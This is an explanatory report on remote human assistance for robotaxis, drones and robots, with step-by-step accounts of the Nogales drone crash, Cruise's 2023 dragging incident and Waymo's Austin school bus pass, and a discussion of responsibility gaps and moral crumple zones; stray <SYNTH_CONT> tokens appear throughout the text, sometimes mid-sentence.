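Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions its cars send to agents. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a second check. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often agents had corrected a bad decision. Waymo did not report how many of the 7,000 crossings followed an agent's answer, so that figure does not settle the matter.

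Accounts of the failure differ on its cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* states that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's account attributes the failure to the backlog and does not mention a lost connection. Both may have contributed, but more staff would help only with a backlog. A car that can cross a junction or pull over without contacting staff would cope with either problem.

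The scale of the failure is also uncertain. CBS News gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions. Out of 7,000 crossings, that would be a failure rate of about 0.9%, but the two numbers may not cover the same streets or hours, and some stopped cars may have gone unreported. Three weeks later, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo had still not given the state regulator a total and had conceded only that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

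In a written filing to the regulator, Waymo reported two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car by hand during the worst of the outage. It also cautioned that without an expert review of each stop, it is not always clear whether a car needed the help it received. An answer may arrive just as the car was about to move anyway. A count of answered requests would therefore be better than nothing, but it would overstate how much the cars depend on people.

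Waymo's cars have since got stuck for other reasons. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the mayor asked California for new standards for major events and emergencies, after Waymo vehicles added to gridlock on Independence Day. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November when several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Software designed to handle power cuts does little to protect against a holiday crowd or a flood. All three events affected many cars in one city at once, which is when a shared pool of helpers is least able to cope.

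### Surgical robots

A surgeon usually operates one surgical robot at a time. In the most common arrangement, the surgeon sits at a console in the operating theatre and the instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. *Levels of Autonomy in FDA-Cleared Surgical Robots*, a 2024 review by Lee and colleagues, classified 49 systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2015 and 2023. Its scale runs from 1 to 5 and is separate from the one for cars. The review put 86% of the systems at Level 1, where the robot assists and the surgeon stays in control. Only 6% reached Level 3, where the robot can carry out a plan that a surgeon has approved.

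*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2016), the best-known study of what goes wrong, analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. About three-quarters of the reports described malfunctions without an injury or death. Burnt or broken instrument pieces fell into the patient in 14.7% of all reports, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6%. In 7.3%, the surgical team had to finish the operation without the robot.

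Alemzadeh and colleagues could also estimate how many operations surgeons had performed with robots, the kind of denominator that is missing for Tesla. They found about 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 operations, or one in 1,200, and the rate stayed fairly steady over the years. The count of deaths and injuries is less reliable than the estimate of operations, because hospitals and manufacturers do not report every event and a report does not prove that the robot caused the harm. If they reported only one injury in ten, the true rate would be closer to one in 120.

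The reports are even less useful for dividing responsibility between surgeon and machine. When an instrument moves unexpectedly, the cause may be a worn cable, a software fault or a control the surgeon touched by accident. Investigators need both the robot's log of commands and movements and the surgeon's account to tell which it was. The data also end in 2013, so they describe robots that copied a surgeon's movements, not robots that learned to operate.

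Researchers have since built systems that perform whole steps of an operation. In 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University described one, *SRT-H*, that learned from recorded demonstrations. One part of the software chooses the next action and puts it into words, such as an instruction to place a clip, and another part turns those words into movements. A person can correct the robot by speaking to it. The robot successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, without help.

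Even with eight successes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 30%. The organs came from dead animals, so the robot did not have to handle breathing or bleeding. The experiment shows that a learned system can complete a delicate sequence on its own, but not how often a surgeon would have to step in during real operations, or whether the surgeon would be ready to do so. A hospital that adopted such a robot would need to record every takeover, including those that ended well.

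### Home robots

Waymo's remote agents sometimes check whether a car is occupied, and Tesla's can talk with passengers. Some companies limit what their remote staff can see or how long they keep the data. Motional gives its staff only the outside cameras, with no video or sound from the cabin, and once a session ends, May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streamed to its staff. A household robot's remote staff cannot be limited to outside views, because the robot works inside the home.

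The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot called NEO in October 2025. If the robot has not learned a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. When Joanna Stern tried the robot for the *Wall Street Journal* that month, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task she saw. Recordings of remote sessions can also be used to train the software to do the chores alone.

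1X told Stern that employees could not connect without the owner's approval, that software could blur people in the picture and that owners could mark areas as off limits. These promises protect the owner better than anyone else in the home. A guest, a child or a cleaner may not know that an employee is connected. Blurring people does not hide a letter on the table or a voice in the next room, and the promises do not cover how long 1X keeps the recording.

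NEO has rings of light on its head that show its state. A light can warn people that somebody is watching, but only if it always comes on during remote control and people know what it means. A spoken announcement at the start and end of each session would be clearer to a visitor. People also need a warning when Tau Robotics' remotely guided robots clean, because someone in the room may take the robot for an ordinary appliance.

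Uncertainty about whether software or a person is controlling a home robot also affects safety. People who think the software is in charge may not realise that the robot's movements lag behind a distant person's decisions. They may expect it to understand a shout if they think a person is in charge. If the robot knocks over a child, investigators will need to know who or what was moving it at the time. NHTSA's reporting order covers road vehicles, so it would not require a report of the accident, and the company's own log might be the only record.

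## Three investigated failures, step by step

A machine's log is most useful when investigators can compare it with what the people around it saw and did. Investigators could do this for a drone that crashed in Arizona in 2006. They had detailed data from a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, but very little from its remote staff. The NTSB is still investigating a robotaxi that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, but it has published the order of events.

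### Nogales: a camera setting that stopped an engine

Early on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. Its pilot, who worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, sat in a control station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The station had a flight console and a nearly identical camera console, where a Border Patrol agent operated the drone's camera. If the flight console failed, the pilot could fly from the camera console.

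NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explains that one lever on the camera console had two functions:

| Lever position | While the console runs the camera | While the console flies the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the camera's iris | Opens the fuel valve |
| Middle | Locks the iris | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine |
| Back | Narrows the iris | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind |

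The lever was usually in the middle, which was harmless for the camera but would stop the engine as soon as the console took over the flying.

Before take-off, a technician had been unable to connect the flight console to the aircraft. On the advice of General Atomics' support staff, he swapped the main processor cards of the two consoles, and both then worked. The NTSB later warned that such a swap may only move a fault to the backup.

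The pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 am. Soon afterwards, a screen on the flight console went blank, then came back with frozen data. The technician advised him to switch consoles, and the Border Patrol agent gave up the seat and left the station. The checklist required the pilot to match the camera console's levers to those on the flight console and to have a second person in the other seat. He did neither, and later said he had been in a hurry.

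According to the times recorded in NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), control passed to the camera console at 3:32:57, with the lever in the position that cuts off fuel. Four seconds later, an engine warning appeared on a display. The station kept receiving data from the aircraft until 3:35:03, so the crew had about two minutes in which they might have noticed the mistake and restarted the engine.

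They did not realise the engine had stopped. The station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician took it to mean the drone had lost its satellite link. The camera console's main display was not showing engine data, which a camera operator doesn't need. Another screen mixed the engine warning with less urgent ones. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. According to the technician, the pilot said the camera console had frozen too, although the recordings show it was working.

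The crew then switched off the ground transmitter, a remedy for a different fault, so that the drone would start its lost-link routine, in which it climbs to 15,000 feet and flies a preset course until the station reconnects. Without an engine it could only glide, and it soon sank behind the terrain, out of radio range. The drone had also shut down its satellite link to save battery power, and the automatic engine restart could not work without that link. The pilot's former instructor, whom he had phoned for help, came over from a nearby hangar and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions, but by then the station could not reach the aircraft. It crashed at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house, without injuring anyone.

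Air traffic controllers were missing information too. The drone's transponder, which reports its identity and height, had lost power. The pilot told the controllers that he had lost the link, but not that the aircraft was descending, so they expected it to fly its usual lost-link route at 15,000 feet. As a precaution, one of them closed all the airspace below that route.

Joint action failed during the handover, when control of the aircraft moved to the camera console but the flight console's lever setting did not. The software then treated a camera setting as a command to stop the engine, a clear case of mode confusion.

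The pilot was poorly prepared for this. He had flown the Predator A, which has no such lever, for 519 hours, but the Predator B for only 27. He had also not completed the training units on handovers. The border agency had approved him verbally, on condition that an instructor was in the control station. Staff had also come to treat frozen consoles as routine. A log listed 16 lockups since December 2005, but nobody had found the cause.

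The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. It listed three contributing factors: the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the border agency's weak oversight. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) sets out 22 recommendations, 17 for the border agency and five for the Federal Aviation Administration. They include distinct warnings for urgent faults, a backup pilot and a transponder that keeps working when the engine stops.

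One proposed design change would block a transfer between consoles while their levers were in different positions. This should protect a hurried pilot better than a checklist, because it doesn't depend on the pilot's memory. The NTSB could not judge whether the change had solved the problem, since the agency and General Atomics had not released the details. It did credit the agency with strengthening its procedures, training and oversight after the crash.

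### San Francisco: a car that moved again

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against a red light when she paused in front of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane and drove away. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. Cruise (2024) published an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

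| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, the last moment at which braking could prevent a collision |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 | The car stops, then starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts to resistance from her body |
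| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

The car drove on because its software misclassified the collision. The software had tracked the woman correctly until shortly after the Nissan hit her, but then it estimated her position wrongly and classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after this kind of side impact instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error made the software reject that position. The sensors briefly detected the woman's legs while she was under the car, but the software neither identified nor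 tracked them.

The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it could have gone up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to bring a car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. That usually makes sense after a minor collision, but it is dangerous when someone may be under the car.

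Remote staff had almost no chance to intervene. Just after the impact, the car sent a three-second clip with sound to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. Luu's detailed notes on the inquiry include a message in which Cruise's chief operating officer wrote that the car had moved before remote assistance connected. But in Cruise's interviews, one operator described seeing the woman land on the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another said the car "was already pulling over to the side". These accounts may be compatible. The car first stopped after 1.8 seconds, so the clip may have shown it starting to move again.

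The inquiry could not establish exactly what the remote team saw (Fortune, 2024). Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after Cruise made large job cuts that December. One operator declined an interview and the other did not reply.

In notes for a briefing the next morning, Cruise attributed the pull-over to remote assistance, which it said had classified the crash as minor. Exponent's explanation that the car's software classified the crash is more plausible, because a person would have had less than two seconds to receive the clip, understand it and respond.

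### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise's staff found out about the dragging in stages. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. At 3:45 am, an engineering director used data from the remote assistance centre to work out that the car had gone one or two car lengths with the woman probably underneath. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where staff discussed it.

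A full video had been ready since 2:14 am, but the computer system did not notify anyone until it had processed all the car's other data, more than four hours later. By then Cruise had issued a press statement about the Nissan's role. Senior managers decided not to correct or add to it. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even though senior members of their team knew this was wrong.

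NHTSA had asked by email whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that the woman was trapped. Before the video meeting that morning, Cruise's deputy general counsel described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue". But nobody from Cruise mentioned it in the meeting. The engineering director played the video over a poor home internet connection, and the picture kept freezing or going blank.

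California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) got a similar briefing an hour later and afterwards said it did not believe it had seen the full video. City police, fire and transport officials watched a clear version that afternoon, noticed the dragging and asked about it. Cruise had planned to rely on the video instead of explaining what it showed, which only worked when viewers could see it properly. Unlike the brigade commander in Klein and colleagues' Army exercise, Cruise's staff did not check that viewers had noticed what mattered.

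Cruise uploaded the full video for NHTSA that afternoon, but left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports. According to Luu's notes, a paralegal filed the ten-day report, and nobody had told the paralegal to add the missing facts. The 30-day report included them.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds after a collision. In December, the California Public Utilities Commission ordered the company to show why it should not be penalized for giving incomplete and misleading information. Fortune (2024) reported the following month that the possible fine was $1.5 million, that Cruise had offered $75,000, and that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating.

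The penalties that followed were for Cruise's reporting of the crash, not for how its car drove. Cruise settled with the commission for $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

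Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. The later admission also makes its account look too generous.

### Austin: a wrong answer to a cautious car

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. The NTSB reconstructed what happened next:

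1. Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The robotaxi sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the robotaxi.
4. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The robotaxi drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Six vehicles therefore passed the bus, including the robotaxi. None of them crashed.

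The robotaxi was in a safe position before it requested help, and it left that position because the agent gave a mistaken answer. Waymo's software was allowed to reject the answer but did not. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see, how long the agent took or how the software evaluated the answer.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the mistake. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so the answer "No" does not show which part the agent got wrong. Two separate questions would have made the mistake easier to trace, and perhaps to catch. For example, if the software had already identified a school bus, it could have flagged an answer that the vehicle wasn't one.

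The other traffic may also have contributed. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) states that the passing vehicles prompted the robotaxi's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If The Star is right, drivers who were breaking the law lowered the software's confidence in a correct decision. They could have misled the agent in the same way.

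The agent worked in Michigan, so the incident shows that employing agents in the United States is not enough to prevent serious mistakes. It is not evidence about Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update how their software handled school buses. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The car did stop in the 12 January incident, so the incident does not show that the update failed. A better detector would not have prevented the agent's mistake unless the software also gave it priority over the agent.

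Other incidents give more reason for doubt. *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted about two dozen by January. Audacy (2026) reported that the NTSB later added another, from 25 March, to its investigation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, argues that Waymo had already failed twice to fix the problem. He adds that the company refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and that state regulators had taken no visible action. Waymo has since worked with the district on tests of the buses' lights and stop arms.

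School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) has a misleading title. As of early September 2026, the NTSB had reported the agent's wrong answer in a preliminary account but had not determined a probable cause. Koopman expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and Koopman notes that NHTSA has failed to respond satisfactorily to several of the NTSB's earlier recommendations on automated vehicles.

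### What the cases can and cannot prove

The three failures began in different parts of the joint system, and the people involved had very different amounts of time to correct them.

| | Nogales | San Francisco | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where joint action broke | The handover between consoles | The software's reading of the collision | The agent's answer, which the software accepted |
| Time to correct the error | About two minutes | Less than nine seconds | Not published |
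| Safeguard that failed | A checklist | An automatic pull-over | A question to a person |
| Change that could have helped | Blocking the transfer until the levers matched | Staying still until someone had looked under the car | Staying still while the cameras showed active signals |

Adding a person would not have been enough to prevent any of these three failures, because people were already involved in each. The control station in Arizona had a pilot, a technician and a sensor operator, Cruise had a remote assistance centre, and Waymo's agent answered the question. The outcome depended on whether the person had the right information and enough time, and on what the machine did in the meantime. Both robotaxis would have done less harm or none by staying where they were. Staying still does not always work, though, because a stationary car can block a fire engine and a drone cannot stop in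 the air.

One well-documented case can prove that a mechanism is real or disprove a claim that something never happens. The Nogales case showed that a camera setting could stop an engine, which an engineer might previously have dismissed as far-fetched. The seven companies that answered Senator Markey all said that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but in Austin the software followed a wrong answer and drove past a school bus that was loading.

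A single case cannot show how often a mechanism causes harm. In 2004, before the Nogales failure, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone stopped after its crew switched operating positions, but that crew managed to restart it. Two cases show that the fault could recur, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many times crews switched consoles. The 16 lockups in the log don't provide that number, because crews sometimes restarted the equipment instead of switching.

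A single failure may reveal little about how often such failures happen, even when the number of miles driven is known. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If the company counted correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. The rate of dragging after a collision is even more uncertain, because it also depends on how often someone ends up under a car.

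The dispute in Austin is partly about which denominator to use. Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, while Koopman roughly estimates that the cars break the rules perhaps ten times as often. People committed most of the thousands of violations the district has recorded, but they also do most of the driving. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times it encountered a stopped bus.

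The counts also depend on how violations are detected. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles failing to stop. In Atlanta, where Waymo's cars have also passed school buses, reports depend on someone seeing it happen, so a lower count there would not show that the cars stop more reliably.

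## Who is to blame: the arguments and the studies of how people judge

In Austin, a Waymo robotaxi passed a school bus after a remote agent gave a wrong answer and the car's software followed it. Waymo had built a system that relied on such answers, so the agent, the software and the company all helped cause this. But causing a bad outcome is not the same as deserving blame for it. Philosophers argue about who ought to be blamed. Psychologists measure whom people do blame, and a finding that most people blame the operator would not show that they are right.

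### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of responsibility require that a person had control over what they did, which includes having another option, and knew the relevant facts. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains how these conditions normally apply to people who make and use machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, usually in a manual. An operator who follows the manual can predict the machine's behaviour and so accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because candles are not supposed to explode.

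Distance can excuse an operator. In one of Matthias's examples, a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm when it falls into a hole. The picture is poor, and radio signals take 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss and society bears it. But the delay and the poor picture excuse only the steering, and a manager who ordered the drive despite the storm may still have made a bad decision.

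Sharing a task with an AI can weaken either condition for blame, control or knowledge. The drone pilot at Nogales had about two minutes to restart the engine but didn't know it had stopped. Cruise's remote operators noticed signs of a collision, but the car began to move again within about two seconds. A developer has months to change the software, and so has more control than the pilot or the operators, but doesn't know which street the car will be on or what the operator will answer.

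A shared-control system can cause harm even when neither partner makes a bad choice, as in the earlier obstacle example, where averaging two safe commands caused a crash. The operator is not half to blame just because they supplied half of the command. They chose a safe path and may not have known that the software would cancel it. The designer who chose to average the commands had more control over that crash. Designers have had less excuse for not knowing about this flaw since Trautman described it in 2015.

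### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias is mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while they work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a machine's action only if they had enough control over the machine and could predict what it would do.
2. The behaviour of a machine that learns at work depends partly on what it encounters there.
3. For some of its actions, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control or could have predicted them.
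4. Nobody is responsible for those actions.

Suppose the Mars vehicle now steers itself, remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross, and falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command and the programmer's method was sound, but the vehicle based its decision on pictures it had collected on Mars. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. If it uses a neural network, its developers can test it but can't read a list of what it has learned. He thinks society can't do without such machines, so it has to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

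Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death and no one can answer for the deaths these weapons cause. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and they could not control its choices once it had learned from experience. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target. The machine can't take the blame either, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and Sparrow doubts that a machine ever will. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but aren't fully responsible for them.

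Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow thinks a version of it remains if the person depends on an AI for information. A pilot may fire at an aircraft because software has wrongly marked it as hostile. A remote assistant has a similar problem if a display built from the car's detections leaves out a cyclist.

The weakest step in Matthias's argument is from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible for it". Suppose tests show that a company's remote agents wrongly tell a car it can pass a stopped school bus once in every 2,000 times they are asked, and the cars will ask 10,000 times a year. Nobody can predict which answers will be wrong, but managers should expect about five wrong answers a year. The chance of a year without any is less than 1%.

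Matthias rejects the appeal to statistics because a good average does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. That is true, but managers decide whether to run a service, not what each answer says. They know the service will produce about five dangerous answers a year, and that is enough to make them responsible for running it. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling a learning machine without a proper warning of its dangers, though he treats this as a separate question.

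### Four gaps with different remedies

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers several things, each of which can be missing on its own. The table applies their four gaps to remote operation.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The agent, engineer and manager all have a good excuse for an avoidable crash | Give at least one of them the knowledge and power to prevent it |
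| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own part to others | An agent can't tell an injured person why the car followed the answer | Teach agents how the software uses their answers |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision | A regulator can't justify a permit because the company keeps its error rates secret | Require disclosure and employ people who understand the data |
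| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | Engineers expect agents to catch mistakes, while agents expect the software to | Assign the duty clearly and provide the training and time it requires |

Many of these gaps are older than AI. In any large organisation, many people can each contribute a little to a disaster without any of them clearly deserving blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. AI adds participants and makes the software harder to understand.

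Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that any single remedy will work. Software that can explain its decisions may help investigators after a crash, but it doesn't give an agent more time beforehand. A compensation fund pays victims but doesn't necessarily make anyone more careful. Better software would not have fixed Cruise's dealings with its regulators, since dozens of employees knew about the dragging.

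Some philosophers think a gap in culpability can be acceptable. A bridge may collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some of these gaps are unavoidable, but object that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care for AI. They also argue that engineers should not settle it alone, since their view may reflect the interests of their profession.

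Another reply is that responsibility stays with the organisation that chose the arrangement. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads can be culpable for what it does. Prosecutors charged the operator of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also assign some blame to Uber for testing unsafe features on public roads and to the state authorities for allowing it. This reply is strongest when the organisation knew about the danger or should have looked for it, and weaker when a careful company's system has a fault that no reasonable test would have found.

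Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. An executive who did this for a fleet of robotaxis would have a strong reason to ask for error rates before the launch. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't by itself make the executive deserve it. If they couldn't have prevented a crash, punishing them would be unfair in much the same way that Sparrow worries it would be unfair to punish commanders, though less so because the executive consented.

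### Meaningful human control over a one-word answer

Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but doesn't control it in a way that makes them responsible. They propose two conditions that a system must meet, tracking and tracing.

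*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. It must do the right thing now, and it would have to act differently if those facts changed. Software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies did not meet this condition, because it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

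For a school bus, the main reason is the children's safety and the crucial fact is whether the signals are active. The Austin robotaxi correctly stopped for the signals, but after the agent answered "No", it followed that answer instead. One failure doesn't prove that the whole system fails the condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to be sufficiently reliable, not perfect.

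High accuracy would not prove that the system meets the condition either. Suppose cars send 1,000 questions about school buses, and the signals are active in only 50 cases. An agent who always answers "No" is right 95% of the time but wrong in all 50 cases where the signals are active. To test for tracking, a company could show agents pairs of scenes that differ only in the bus's signals and check whether the answer and the car's behaviour both change.

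*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to realise that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The agent may know that a wrong answer could endanger a child, but not whether the software will check it. An engineer may know that the software gives the answer a lot of weight, but believe that any mistake is the agent's responsibility. If nobody else has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, the system fails the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem in an army whose programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while its commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

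Tracing can also lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for drinking before driving. The Nogales pilot didn't know why the drone was losing height, but he had skipped the checklist that would have prevented the problem. Some responsibility goes further back, to the border agency, which did not ensure that the required instructor was present.

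Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do their job, and that designers must make this check possible. An agent answering a yes-or-no question could reasonably ask how much the software relies on the answer, whether more video is available, and what happens if the agent is unsure. If answering "unsure" keeps the car where it is, the agent has an alternative to guessing. A manager who sees the error rates and can suspend the service would also help to meet the tracing condition, even without answering questions.

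This account permits a high degree of autonomy because it doesn't require a person to make every decision as it happens. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can be in full control of it. The difficult part is deciding whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. A passenger in a hurry and a parent at the bus stop may want different things from the same car, and the two conditions alone don't settle whose wishes it should follow.

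### The moral crumple zone

If there is a responsibility gap, people may still blame someone who doesn't deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can assign responsibility to a person who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

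Elish examined well-known accidents, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, along with the press coverage of them. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a control-room light made it appear closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots let the aircraft stall. In both cases the operators made serious mistakes, but they had confusing information, and automation had been running much of the system until then.

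Companies often promise that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. Elish's summary in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* contrasts this promise with the more complicated way people and robots share control in practice. After a failure, the promise makes it easy to ask why the human did not intervene, even if they had no time to.

The recent cases provide some support. In its briefing notes, Cruise attributed its car's second movement to remote assistance staff, who had almost no time to act. The premature magazine headline about Austin blamed human error. The agent did make a mistake, but the headline did not mention that the software had accepted it.

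However, a formal investigation can spread responsibility more widely than the first accounts of an accident do. The authorities penalised Cruise as a company for its misleading reports, and there is no sign that they penalised its remote operators. At Nogales, the NTSB cited failures by the manufacturer and the border agency as well as by the pilot.

Famous accidents can show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are, because a researcher may choose the cases that fit. A stronger test would take every accident of a certain type, have one group of experts rate how much control the operator had, and have another group record whom the official reports blamed. Suppose there were 50 accidents in which the operator had little control and 50 in which they had a lot:

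| Result | Operator mainly blamed, little control | Operator mainly blamed, a lot of control |
|---|---|---|
| Would support Elish | 30 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Would count against her | 3 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

In the first row, blame hardly depends on control, while in the second, operators with little control usually escape blame. The experts who rate control must not know who was blamed, because sympathy for a blamed operator might lead them to rate that operator's control as low.

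### Whom people blame when both drivers err

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested part of this idea with hypothetical crashes. Participants allocated blame after a car with a primary and a secondary driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some cases only one driver made a mistake, as when the secondary driver overrode a safe course. In others both did, as when the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in.

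When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether person or machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore the carmakers. He thinks governments may need to regulate the safety of these cars directly, because public pressure after shared-control crashes could be too weak.

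When both drivers made a mistake, people put more of the blame on the human for a failure that both could have prevented, which supports Elish's claim. The claim is limited, though, because people did not protect the technology by blaming the human when only the machine was at fault.

The experiment does not test the condition that matters most to Elish, an operator with little real control. Researchers could add it by giving the human driver half a second to react in one version of the story and ten seconds in another. If participants blamed both drivers equally, that would be strong evidence for a moral crumple zone. If they mostly excused the driver who had half a second, that would be evidence that people take control into account when they know the facts.

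Outside an experiment, people often don't know the facts. Participants in the study by Awad and colleagues were told who had made a mistake, whereas people who read about Cruise's crash learned at first about the Nissan but not about the dragging. A moral crumple zone could form at that stage, when a company's first account determines which mistakes the public hears about. Remote operators may also be blamed differently from drivers, because they aren't in the car and the public may not know they exist until a company mentions them.

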